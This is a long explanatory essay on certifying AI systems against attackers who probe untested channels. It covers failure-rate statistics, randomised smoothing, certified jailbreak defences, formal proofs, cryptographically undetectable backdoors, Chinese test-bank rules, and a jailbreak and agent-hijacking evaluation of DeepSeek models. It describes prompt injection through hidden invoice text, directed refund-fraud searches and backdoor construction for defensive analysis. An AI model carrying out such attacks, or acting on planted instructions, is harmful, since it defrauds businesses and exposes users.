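# Conformity testing of AI against attackers who choose what was not tested

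## What conformity testing is, and how an attacker differs from a fault

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker, or an outside body, shows that a product meets a written requirement. Electrical goods, toys and radio transmitters go through it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, extends the procedure to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must show, among other things, that the systems are robust, meaning that they keep behaving acceptably when their inputs or surroundings change. Some of those changes are accidental, but others are made by people who want the system to fail and are free to try whatever the testers skipped.

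### From requirement to certificate

NIST, the US standards institute, summarizes the procedure in a slide deck as four questions: how should the product perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? A legislature, regulator, standards committee or large customer answers the first by setting the requirement. To answer the second, a laboratory tests the product, or an inspector or auditor examines it or the records. Somebody then answers the third by signing a statement, called an attestation, that the evidence is good enough. The fourth is about surveillance, which means repeat checks after the attestation is signed, sometimes on goods that the checkers take from the market.

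Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the same institute, strictly separate testing from signing. A test only produces data, and someone, not necessarily the tester, later decides whether the product conforms. The signed document is a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer signs it and a certificate if an independent body does. Manufacturers generally sign their own declarations where a bad product would do little harm, or where fines and recalls can deal with it afterwards. A certificate ought to carry more weight because the certifier has no stake in the sale, although the NIST slides note that certifiers have a financial interest in the assessment.

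The signature permits different things under different schemes. Under Energy Star, the voluntary American efficiency programme, a certificate earns the maker a label. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment and obtain the CE marking before putting the system on the European market (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, *Lost in Vagueness*, 2025).

A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe, when the standard covers only the cord. The pot can legitimately pass, on good evidence, without anyone having examined the heating element. Much of the difficulty in certifying AI systems against attack comes from the same kind of gap, except that an attacker deliberately looks for what was not tested.

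A management-system certificate, such as one for the information-security standard ISO 27001, attests to how an organisation runs its affairs rather than to any product. A firm can hold one and still sell a chatbot that no tester has tried to trick.

### Audits and company frameworks

Two other procedures yield assurances that sound much the same. One is the third-party audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for verification of an AI developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. The auditors would check the company against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company as well as its product, including how it uses its models internally and how it makes safety decisions. Such an audit gives customers, investors and insurers a reason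 to believe or doubt what the company tells them, but it does not by itself permit anyone to sell anything.

The strength of that reason depends on how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, ranging from heavy reliance on what the company provides, near the bottom, to being able to rule out serious deception by the company, at the top. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and regard the upper two as not yet feasible. Demand for audits is growing anyway. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of that month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The promise is part of an accord that Semafor calls nonbinding, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI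 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The other procedure is the company safety framework, a developer's published rules for which tests and safeguards a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) needs before the developer trains it further or releases it. The company writes the requirements, arranges the tests and decides whether the model has passed. If it has, the company may go ahead with the training or release. The two procedures overlap when an auditor checks whether a company followed its framework. An auditor who does only that will miss whatever the framework left out, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures.

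### The parts of a robustness claim

A test of robustness has to specify which performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, the researchers ran six attack algorithms, each at three strengths, designed to make the network give wrong answers. In the other, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the researchers trained the network on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams used the same score for how well the network tells diseased from healthy, and compared it before and after these changes. A good result in either study could be called robustness, but it would not show how the network performs under the conditions in the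 other.

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a robustness claim must identify the system or component under assessment, the behaviour that counts as acceptable, the conditions under which the system will maintain that behaviour, and the criterion a tester uses to decide whether it does. The paper's example is an image classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy when the test images carry random noise of a stated severity. Blur and fog are separate conditions and need separate tests. If the change comes from a person, the claim also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do.

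The same review separates a test, which produces observations about behaviour under particular conditions, from an audit, which judges whether those observations are enough to support the claim. The reviewers screened 2,890 records and kept 74 studies, from which they drew 43 requirements for such audits. They put these to 128 practitioners, whose comments led to one more, on components from outside suppliers. The requirement that matters most for attack is that an audit should define its scope: its claim, the boundary of the system, the kinds of disturbance and failure it considers, and its exclusions, with a justification for each exclusion. About 81% of the practitioners agreed, and one asked for explicit "out-of-scope" boundaries.

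That agreement carries some weight, but not much, because only 8% of the people the researchers invited replied. About four-fifths of the final sample had three years or less of experience in assessing robustness, and more than half were under 25. No one has yet measured whether audits that follow the 44 requirements catch more failures than audits that ignore them. The list is best read as a careful summary of what is considered necessary in the literature. The requirement to disclose scope hardly needs a survey to support it, because a buyer who cannot see what was excluded cannot tell a test of the cord from a test of the coffee pot. However, a published list of what was not tested is also useful to an attacker.

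A claim can also become outdated. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that a conclusion about robustness holds only while the conditions behind it stay the same, so a new model version or a newly discovered attack can invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

The law does not specify the five parts. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no metric or threshold. This leaves the detail to technical standards and, until those exist, largely to the makers.

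### An assistant with five channels

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. (The retailer and every figure about it are invented.) The assistant answers questions about orders, looks up accounts and issues small refunds. It must never reveal one customer's details to another or pay a refund that the retailer's policy forbids.

Most customers type a few lines to the assistant in English, but some hold long conversations, write in other languages, or send photographs of damaged goods. The assistant also reads documents that customers attach, such as invoices and delivery notes. Each of these is a channel, meaning a route or condition that someone can use to attack the system.

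Before launch, a testing firm ran a fixed test suite, meaning that it chose the cases in advance and did not change them in response to the results. All the cases were short English chats. The assistant passed, and the firm signed off. Stated in full, the firm's claim would be roughly that in at least 999 of 1,000 trials (the pass mark), this version of the assistant (the system) does not leak personal details or pay forbidden refunds (the behaviour) when customers reword their requests in short English chats (the changes). The claim assumes that those customers have no inside knowledge and can only type (the threat model).

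That claim may be true, and the testing firm has done nothing dishonest. But the retailer's website will probably say "independently tested for robustness", and readers will assume the tests also covered the photographs and the invoices.

### Why frequency matters for faults and the weakest channel for attacks

Engineers commonly distinguish natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise in normal use, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation. A smudged photograph is a natural change, while an invoice with hidden text telling an AI assistant to approve a refund is a deliberate manipulation called prompt injection. A tester ought to count different things for each kind of robustness.

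Faults arrive by chance, at whatever rate ordinary use produces them, so a rare condition contributes few failures even when the system handles it badly. Let $s_i$ be the share of conversations that come through channel $i$, and $f_i$ the share of those in which the assistant fails. Customers as a whole then meet a failure at the average rate $\sum_i s_i f_i$. An attacker who can pick the channel is not bound by the average. The figure that matters to that person is $\max_i f_i$, the failure rate of the worst channel. With some made-up numbers for the assistant:

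| Channel | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English chats | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Long chats | 4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Other languages | 4% | 1% | 4 |
| Images | 1.5% | 2% | 3 |
| Documents | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |

Ordinary customers run into 28 failures in every 10,000 conversations, or 0.28%. An attacker who sends documents succeeds one time in five, about seventy times as often. If the retailer's engineers halve the failure rate in short English chats, the customers' total drops from 28 to between 23 and 24, but the attacker's odds don't change. If the engineers instead shut off documents altogether, the attacker switches to images and still succeeds one time in fifty, though this is a large improvement.

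The table makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it gives each channel a single failure rate, while attackers choose the message as well as the channel. Tamponi and colleagues describe adversarial changes as non-random and designed to make a wrong output as likely as possible. Testing a thousand ordinary English chats therefore leaves some doubt even about English chats, if an attacker writes them.

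In another respect, the table overstates the danger, because a weak channel matters only if an attacker can reach it without too much effort or expense. If the assistant read only documents uploaded by the retailer's own staff, most outsiders could not exploit the 20%, but a dishonest employee could, as could a supplier whose invoices the staff upload without checking them. The threat model specifies which of these people to worry about, and without one, testers have no principled way to decide which channels to skip. Some systems have no attackers. Tamponi and colleagues mention an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus, for whom resistance to attack need not matter much. In that case, it is sensible to measure the average over realistic conditions.

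An adaptive attacker also studies the defence, or the test itself, and changes the attack to suit, whereas smudged photographs do not become more common because a laboratory has published its test list. The attacker is usually an outsider, here a fraudster seeking refunds, but the tested firm can also act as one. If the retailer knows the test cases beforehand, it can tune the assistant to pass them and change nothing else. Both can exploit a fixed test suite. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail and adjust to what they see, imitates an attacker more closely, though a red team also has limited time and a limited list of channels.

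Anyone who relies on the assistant's certificate therefore needs to know three things. The first is what a pass proves about an attacker who chooses where to try. The second is whether a pass proves any more under rules that require red-teaming than under rules that prescribe a fixed list of tests. The third is who pays when an attacker gets in through an untested channel: the retailer, the model's developer, the firm that signed the certificate, or the customer whose details leaked.

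## What a passed test proves about inputs nobody tried

The retailer's testing firm wanted to show that the assistant fails in at most 1 in 1,000 short English chats. Suppose it ran 1,000 such chats and saw no failures. That would suggest a low failure rate, but it wouldn't show that the rate is zero, because an assistant that fails once in 5,000 chats would usually get through 1,000 without failing.

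### The highest failure rate a clean run leaves open

Let $p$ be the true failure rate, meaning the share of all such chats in which the assistant would fail. If the tests are independent, each one passes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and rule out anything higher:

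$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$, or 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests. The 95% confidence describes the method rather than the assistant, and means that a tester who always reports the limit this way will be wrong at most one time in 20.

The firm's evidence therefore supports only a limit about three times higher than the one it claims. To support a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 chats without a failure. If it had seen one failure in its 1,000 chats, which "999 of 1,000" seems to allow, the upper limit would have been about 0.47%.

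The calculation also assumes that testers sample requests in the proportions that occur in real use. If the firm's staff wrote polite, well-spelled requests, the 0.3% applies only to customers who write that way. It assumes that the tests are independent, too. A thousand rewordings of 50 basic requests may carry little more information than 50 tests, and 50 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 6%. Finally, it assumes that graders notice every failure. If they miss half, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

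Even a perfect random sample of the retailer's traffic would provide little evidence about how the assistant handles documents. Customers attach them in only 0.5% of conversations, so 1,000 tests would include about five. The assistant mishandles one document in five, but the sample would still have a 37% chance of containing no document failures.

### What an attacker can do with 0.3%

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.3%, and an attacker sends it random chats. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 independent tries, and about a 95% chance in 1,000, since $1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95$. Testers use the same equation to calculate their chance of finding a failure.

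Testers can't easily solve this problem by testing more. To claim with 95% confidence that someone making 1,000 random tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, they would need to run about 58,000 tests without a failure. An attacker with a script can make 1,000 tries in an afternoon.

The 0.3% figure is the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, and the true rate may be far lower. At 0.03%, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Passing all 1,000 tests doesn't distinguish well between these two rates. The retailer can also discourage repeated tries, for instance by suspending accounts that keep asking for refunds, since few people will open 230 accounts to steal €20.

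All this assumes that the attacker sends random messages, which no competent attacker does. Suppose the assistant pays a forbidden refund only if a message combines a particular story about a lost parcel, tone and order of requests, and that each of these features appears independently in one random message in ten. Random messages then work once in 1,000 tries. But if the assistant becomes noticeably less firm whenever one feature is right, the attacker can find the features one at a time, in about ten tries each, and get the refund after about 30 tries.

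The advantage of a directed search can be calculated for image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an adversary can usually find a change too small to see that makes a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. The simplest case is a classifier that separates two kinds of image by a flat boundary. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Random noise is spread across that many directions, and typically only about 1/388 of its length (one over the square root of 150,528) points at the boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundary lies can put the entire change into that one direction, and so needs a change several hundred times smaller. The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so the ratio is only a guide.

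Attackers also gain an advantage if they can choose the kind of change they make to an input. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that strong image classifiers were 23.5 percentage points less robust to the worst of several kinds of change than to the average one. The figure comes from one independent researcher's trial of a new tool, so it deserves some caution. But it is consistent with an older benchmark of 16 models that Talluri reviews, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

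### Twenty channels, five of them tested

The retailer's five channels are broad. Suppose its engineers instead count each language and file type as a separate channel, which gives 20, and that one of these, a type of invoice file, is weak. The testing firm has the budget to examine five.

If the firm picks five of the 20 channels at random and keeps the choice secret, it has a 75% chance (15/20) of missing the weak one. Publishing the list beforehand raises that chance to 100%, because an outsider will attack through the other 15 channels, and a retailer that would rather not pay for repairs will harden only the five on the list.

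The firm could instead divide its 1,000 tests evenly among all 20 channels, running 50 on each. If the invoice channel fails 20% of the time, the chance that it passes all 50 is about one in 70,000. If all 1,000 tests pass, the firm can put an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate of the worst channel, whichever that is. For a buyer worried about attack, this is more useful than the 0.3% limit the firm would get by running all 1,000 tests on short English chats, a channel that the attacker won't use.

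Broad testing is presumably difficult because each new channel requires preparation, such as finding translators, collecting photographs or writing long conversations, before the first test can run. A broad test also covers only the channels that somebody thought to list.

### Why secret random tests work better on makers than on outsiders

Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector who can't look everywhere faces someone who would rather not comply and will comply only where a visit seems likely. If the visits are predictable, that person can avoid complying wherever no visit is expected. The inspector does better to choose at random, so that any place might be visited.

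Suppose hardening a channel costs the retailer €20,000, and a regulator fines it €100,000 for each weak channel that a test exposes. If the testing firm secretly picks five of the 20 channels at random, each weak channel has a 25% chance of drawing a fine, or an average fine of €25,000. A retailer that cares only about money will harden all 20. If it knows in advance which five will be tested, it will harden only those and save €300,000. In general, random testing deters neglect when the fine exceeds the cost of hardening divided by the chance of a test, which is four times the cost of hardening in this example.

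The argument depends on a fine that grows with the number of weak channels. If the retailer pays a flat €100,000 however many weaknesses the firm finds, the retailer's best choice is to harden nothing and save €400,000 on repairs. A refused certificate is also a flat penalty. It may be very large if the maker can't sell without the certificate, but a maker that can fix the one exposed fault and reapply loses only time.

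The draw must also stay secret, which is difficult because the tests run through the retailer's own system, where its engineers can read them in the logs. If a testing firm reuses its cases, they are effectively public after the first customer. The firm can safely publish the full list of 20 channels and the odds, though, because the test is meant to encourage makers to prepare for all 20. Repeating the draw also helps. If the firm draws a fresh five every quarter, a weak channel has a 32% chance of escaping all four draws in a year.

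Random testing does not deter outsiders, who pay no fine for a weak channel and can wait until the firm has signed the certificate. An outsider who tried the 20 channels in turn would need about 90 tries on average to get in through the invoices, even if the other 19 never failed. Random testing protects the retailer's customers from outsiders only indirectly, by giving the retailer a reason to repair channels that the firm may never examine.

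### Randomised smoothing and its radius

Sampling can't show how a system behaves on inputs an attacker constructs, but a mathematical proof sometimes can, provided someone can specify exactly which inputs it covers. Randomised smoothing is one well-known way to get such a proof for neural networks. Others had proposed it and proved looser guarantees before Cohen and colleagues found the tight one.

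The method works with any image classifier. The operator makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of every copy, runs the classifier on them all, and takes the most common label as the answer. Because the noise is much larger than a small deliberate change, the label counts for a photograph and for a slightly doctored version of it can't differ by much.

How much they can differ depends on the noise and on how lopsided the vote was. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

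$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. To get the length of a change, square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is $0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33)$, or about 1.16.

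The proof finds the worst case among all two-label classifiers that give the right label the same share of the vote. The right label loses votes fastest when the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. After a change of length $d$, its share is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of length 1 still leaves the right label with 63% of the votes, and a change of 1.16 brings it down to half. Every other classifier that starts with the same share does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how the network works internally.

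Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the operator has to estimate them by sampling, and the $3/n$ rule applies again. If about 300 noisy copies all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The rule's assumption holds here because the defender generates the noise and the attacker cannot influence it.

The guarantee has a price. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues got these results:

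| Radius | Share of images labelled correctly, with the label guaranteed to that radius | Share labelled correctly when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the photographs harder to recognise. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

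The guarantee covers only changes within the radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any longer change, some classifier with the same vote shares would switch its answer. A particular network may still keep its answer under such a change, but the certificate gives no reason to think it will.

The mathematical distance is also a poor match for what people consider a small change. Few viewers will notice if every pixel of a 224-by-224 image is brightened by 8 levels, but the same measure gives that change a length of about 7, six times the radius in the example. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees can move it even further. A fraudster can also send the retailer a picture of somebody else's broken vase without altering any image.

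### Certified defences for language models

The equivalent methods for language models scramble or delete parts of the prompt, because text can't be blurred. One of them, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and uses the majority result. It is suited to stopping attacks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request, since these strings often stop working after a few changes.

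*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the guarantee in full. If each scrambled copy resists the attack with probability $\alpha$, then $N$ copies resist it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this probability is 99.4% if $\alpha = 0.8$ but only 37% if $\alpha = 0.4$, so it depends heavily on $\alpha$. Calculating $\alpha$ requires assuming that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever $k$ or more of its characters change.

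The assumption that an attack always fails once $k$ characters change rarely holds in practice, according to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025). The paper measured two well-known attacks, GCG, which searches for odd strings, and PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request in ordinary language. As more characters changed, their success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore uses a looser condition, that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters change, and fits it to the measurements. The resulting guarantee is more believable for attacks that behave like GCG and PAIR. An adaptive attacker will look for an attack that behaves differently, which may not be hard to find, since a persuasive paragraph remains readable with many typos.

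Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, seek a guarantee that covers every variant of a prompt within a fixed number of changes. Their method keeps the prompt's fixed structure, randomly deletes parts of the rest to make many copies, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses to them. In a simplified version, a message has 100 words and each copy keeps ten at random. If an attacker alters six of the 100 words, about 52% of the copies contain none of the altered words. If the model refused every copy of the original message, it still refuses those 52%, which is a majority. With seven altered words, the unaltered share falls to 47%, which is too small to guarantee a refusal.

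On Llama 3, an older open model from Meta, Cheng and colleagues cut the share of successful gradient-based attacks (automated searches that use the model's own internals) from 84.2% to 1.2%. The defended model scored 94.1% on harmless requests, against 74.3% for methods that scramble characters. Both results are good, and the second matters because nobody will deploy a defence that ruins the product. But the 1.2% was measured against one family of attacks, and the proof covers only messages within a certain number of changes of one that the model already handles safely, so it does not cover a completely new message. Long conversations add another difficulty because an attacker can spread a request over many messages. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses that case.

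### Machine-checked proofs for ordinary software

Much more can be proved about conventional programs than about AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, with its partner Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that began from fuzz tests, which run a program on enormous numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated the condition each existing test checked as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof that the property holds for every input under 64 MB. The core of a proof checker called Rocq verified each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. There are more than $2^{500,000,000}$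 such inputs, so testing a sample could not have proved the property for all of them.

Software can pass a long run of tests and still contain many bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project had already been fuzzing these libraries, but the attempt to prove them safe exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

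The proofs establish only that a program entered at one of 239 specified points will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet these conditions and still return wrong answers. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model in place of the Linux operating system. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies only to the patched code, so people still running the old version can't rely on it.

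Researchers have begun to overcome some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

An attacker will target whatever a proof assumes. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break a compression library with a proof that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. A Claude agent ran 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find a memory overflow in the runtime of the Lean programming language, which the library depends on. The overflow affected every version of Lean. The theorem also covers only archives that the library itself made, and an attacker can write an archive by hand.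 Proof tools for neural networks can have bugs too, and Talluri cites work that found them in three established tools.

The model in the retailer's assistant is a poor candidate for such a proof because, unlike "does not crash", "does not get talked into an undeserved refund" has no exact definition. But if a small conventional program pays the refunds, the retailer can prove that the program never pays more than €50 per order, whatever instructions the model sends. A fraudster could still get €50, but the program would limit the loss through all 20 channels, including any that nobody has listed.

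### Backdoors that testers cannot feasibly detect

A maker, or someone on its staff, can deliberately give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when an input carries a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are backdoors that no feasible test can detect, as long as certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

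"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then privately sells applicants instructions for adjusting the last few digits of the amount they ask for so that the model approves the loan.

A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, offers one way to build such a backdoor. The company adds a component that checks whether the unimportant digits of an application form a valid signature on the rest, and changes the decision if they do. A tester who can only submit applications has no practical way to find one that the model decides differently from an honest model, because that would mean forging a signature. If forgery is as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, about one random application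 in $3 \times 10^{38}$ sets off the backdoor. The $3/n$ limit is still correct for this model, because its failure rate under random testing is practically zero, but someone with the key can make it fail on the first try.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for two simple kinds of model, a company can hide tampering even from an auditor with full access to the model. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. To tell the result from a clean model, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in reasonable time. For one kind of model, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, whose difficulty rests on hard problems about high-dimensional lattices. For the other, a network with a single hidden layer, it is sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern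 in noisy data.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The two models are also far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept. The signature method works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model.

The result implies that a model in which every input has a harmful near neighbour can look exactly like a perfectly robust one, which makes robustness hard to certify. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this problem by testing a modified version of the model, whose answer is a vote over noisy copies of the input. The noise can mask a small trigger, but a malicious trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a larger one. A little extra training by the buyer doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either, since signature-based backdoors can survive it.

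A better remedy is for the buyer to control the training by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. This takes much more computing than honest training alone. It also works only if the buyer knows which algorithm to ask for, and a bank that hired the company for its expertise probably doesn't.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a partial reply. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training data. This attacker can install a trigger rule only if the training process learns it from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples and full access to the model and its training procedure can run the same process and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to reconstruct.

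Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction became reliable together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

The argument assumes that the defender has triggers to learn from. In practice, as Kaneko acknowledges, these come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack that has already happened. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting that a model has one. The argument doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their secret enters through the random numbers or directly through the model's weights. An auditor who suspects that an outsider poisoned some of the training data thus has a reasonable chance of recovering the rule from examples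 of it in use. If the suspect is the company that trained the model, the auditor may need to have observed the training.

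## Rules that prescribe a fixed list of tests

Under most product rules, regulators publish a list of tests and a pass mark, and approve whatever passes. These rules are not designed to catch a maker that hides backdoors. In the example with 20 channels, publishing the list was the worst choice. Rules of this kind have applied to Chinese chatbots, diesel cars and face verification for long enough to show what happens in practice.

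### China's question banks

A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of shaping opinion must assess the chatbot's safety and file a report with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, explains how to do this. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European industry, describes it as the benchmark for the assessment required by Article 17 of China's generative AI rules.

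The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion and promoting terrorism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes three banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each, and counts the results:

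| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third question bank stops companies from passing the second with a chatbot that refuses every question. This bank has to include questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot can't avoid politics altogether.

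A 90% pass mark is lenient against an attacker. A chatbot can give forbidden answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and pass. Someone asking it similar questions at random would have a better than even chance of getting a forbidden answer within seven tries. TC260 partly compensates by requiring companies to take measures such as suspending users who enter illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. But five questions would still get a forbidden answer about 41% of the time, and an attacker can open a second account.

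The pass mark also applies to all 31 risks together, not to each one. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk, so a model that failed every question on three of them would get 7.5% of a 2,000-question bank wrong and pass comfortably. The refusal test is stricter but also scores all subjects together, so a model that answered all 20 questions on one forbidden subject would fail only 4% of the refusal question bank and would usually pass.

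The sample sizes and pass marks are requirements, but the 2,000-question minimum and updating the questions at least once a month are only recommendations. A company that ignores the recommendations can still report that it fully complies with the document. Companies can also carry out the assessment themselves, as long as the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance sign the report.

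The tests don't require anyone to attack the chatbot. A company may add questions that disguise a forbidden request or build up to it over a long conversation, but it has no incentive to, because harder questions can only lower its score. TC260 requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs, including injection attacks, but prescribes no test of whether the monitoring works.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, builds on the earlier document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same pass marks but calls for question banks that cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, including images, audio and video. The retailer's testing firm, which tried only short English chats, would have had to test more than that. However, only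 the 90% mark is in the main text, while the bank sizes, samples, refusal rates and monthly updates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The new standard requires companies to monitor for adversarial attacks, among other things. To check this, an assessor reads the company's documents and looks for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting malicious inputs, and logs. The assessor does not have to try an attack. The standard also drops the limit of three or five attempts and lets each company decide how many to allow.

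Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other AI companies helped draft GB/T 45654, so some of the tested firms influenced the test. This is normal in standard-setting, and these companies know more than most about how chatbots fail.

### DeepSeek under common jailbreaks

A month before the new standard took effect, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built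 on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The evaluation tested for different harms from those the Chinese rules mostly cover, so it doesn't show that the rules failed on their own terms. Its requests concerned harms such as phishing and malware, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, while the Chinese question banks are mostly about political content, discrimination and people's legal rights. The two overlap a little, since the Chinese list includes promoting terrorism, but a model could do very well on one and very badly on the other. TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran model weights locally instead of using hosted services. Any filters or account suspensions on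 DeepSeek's own service would therefore not have affected the result.

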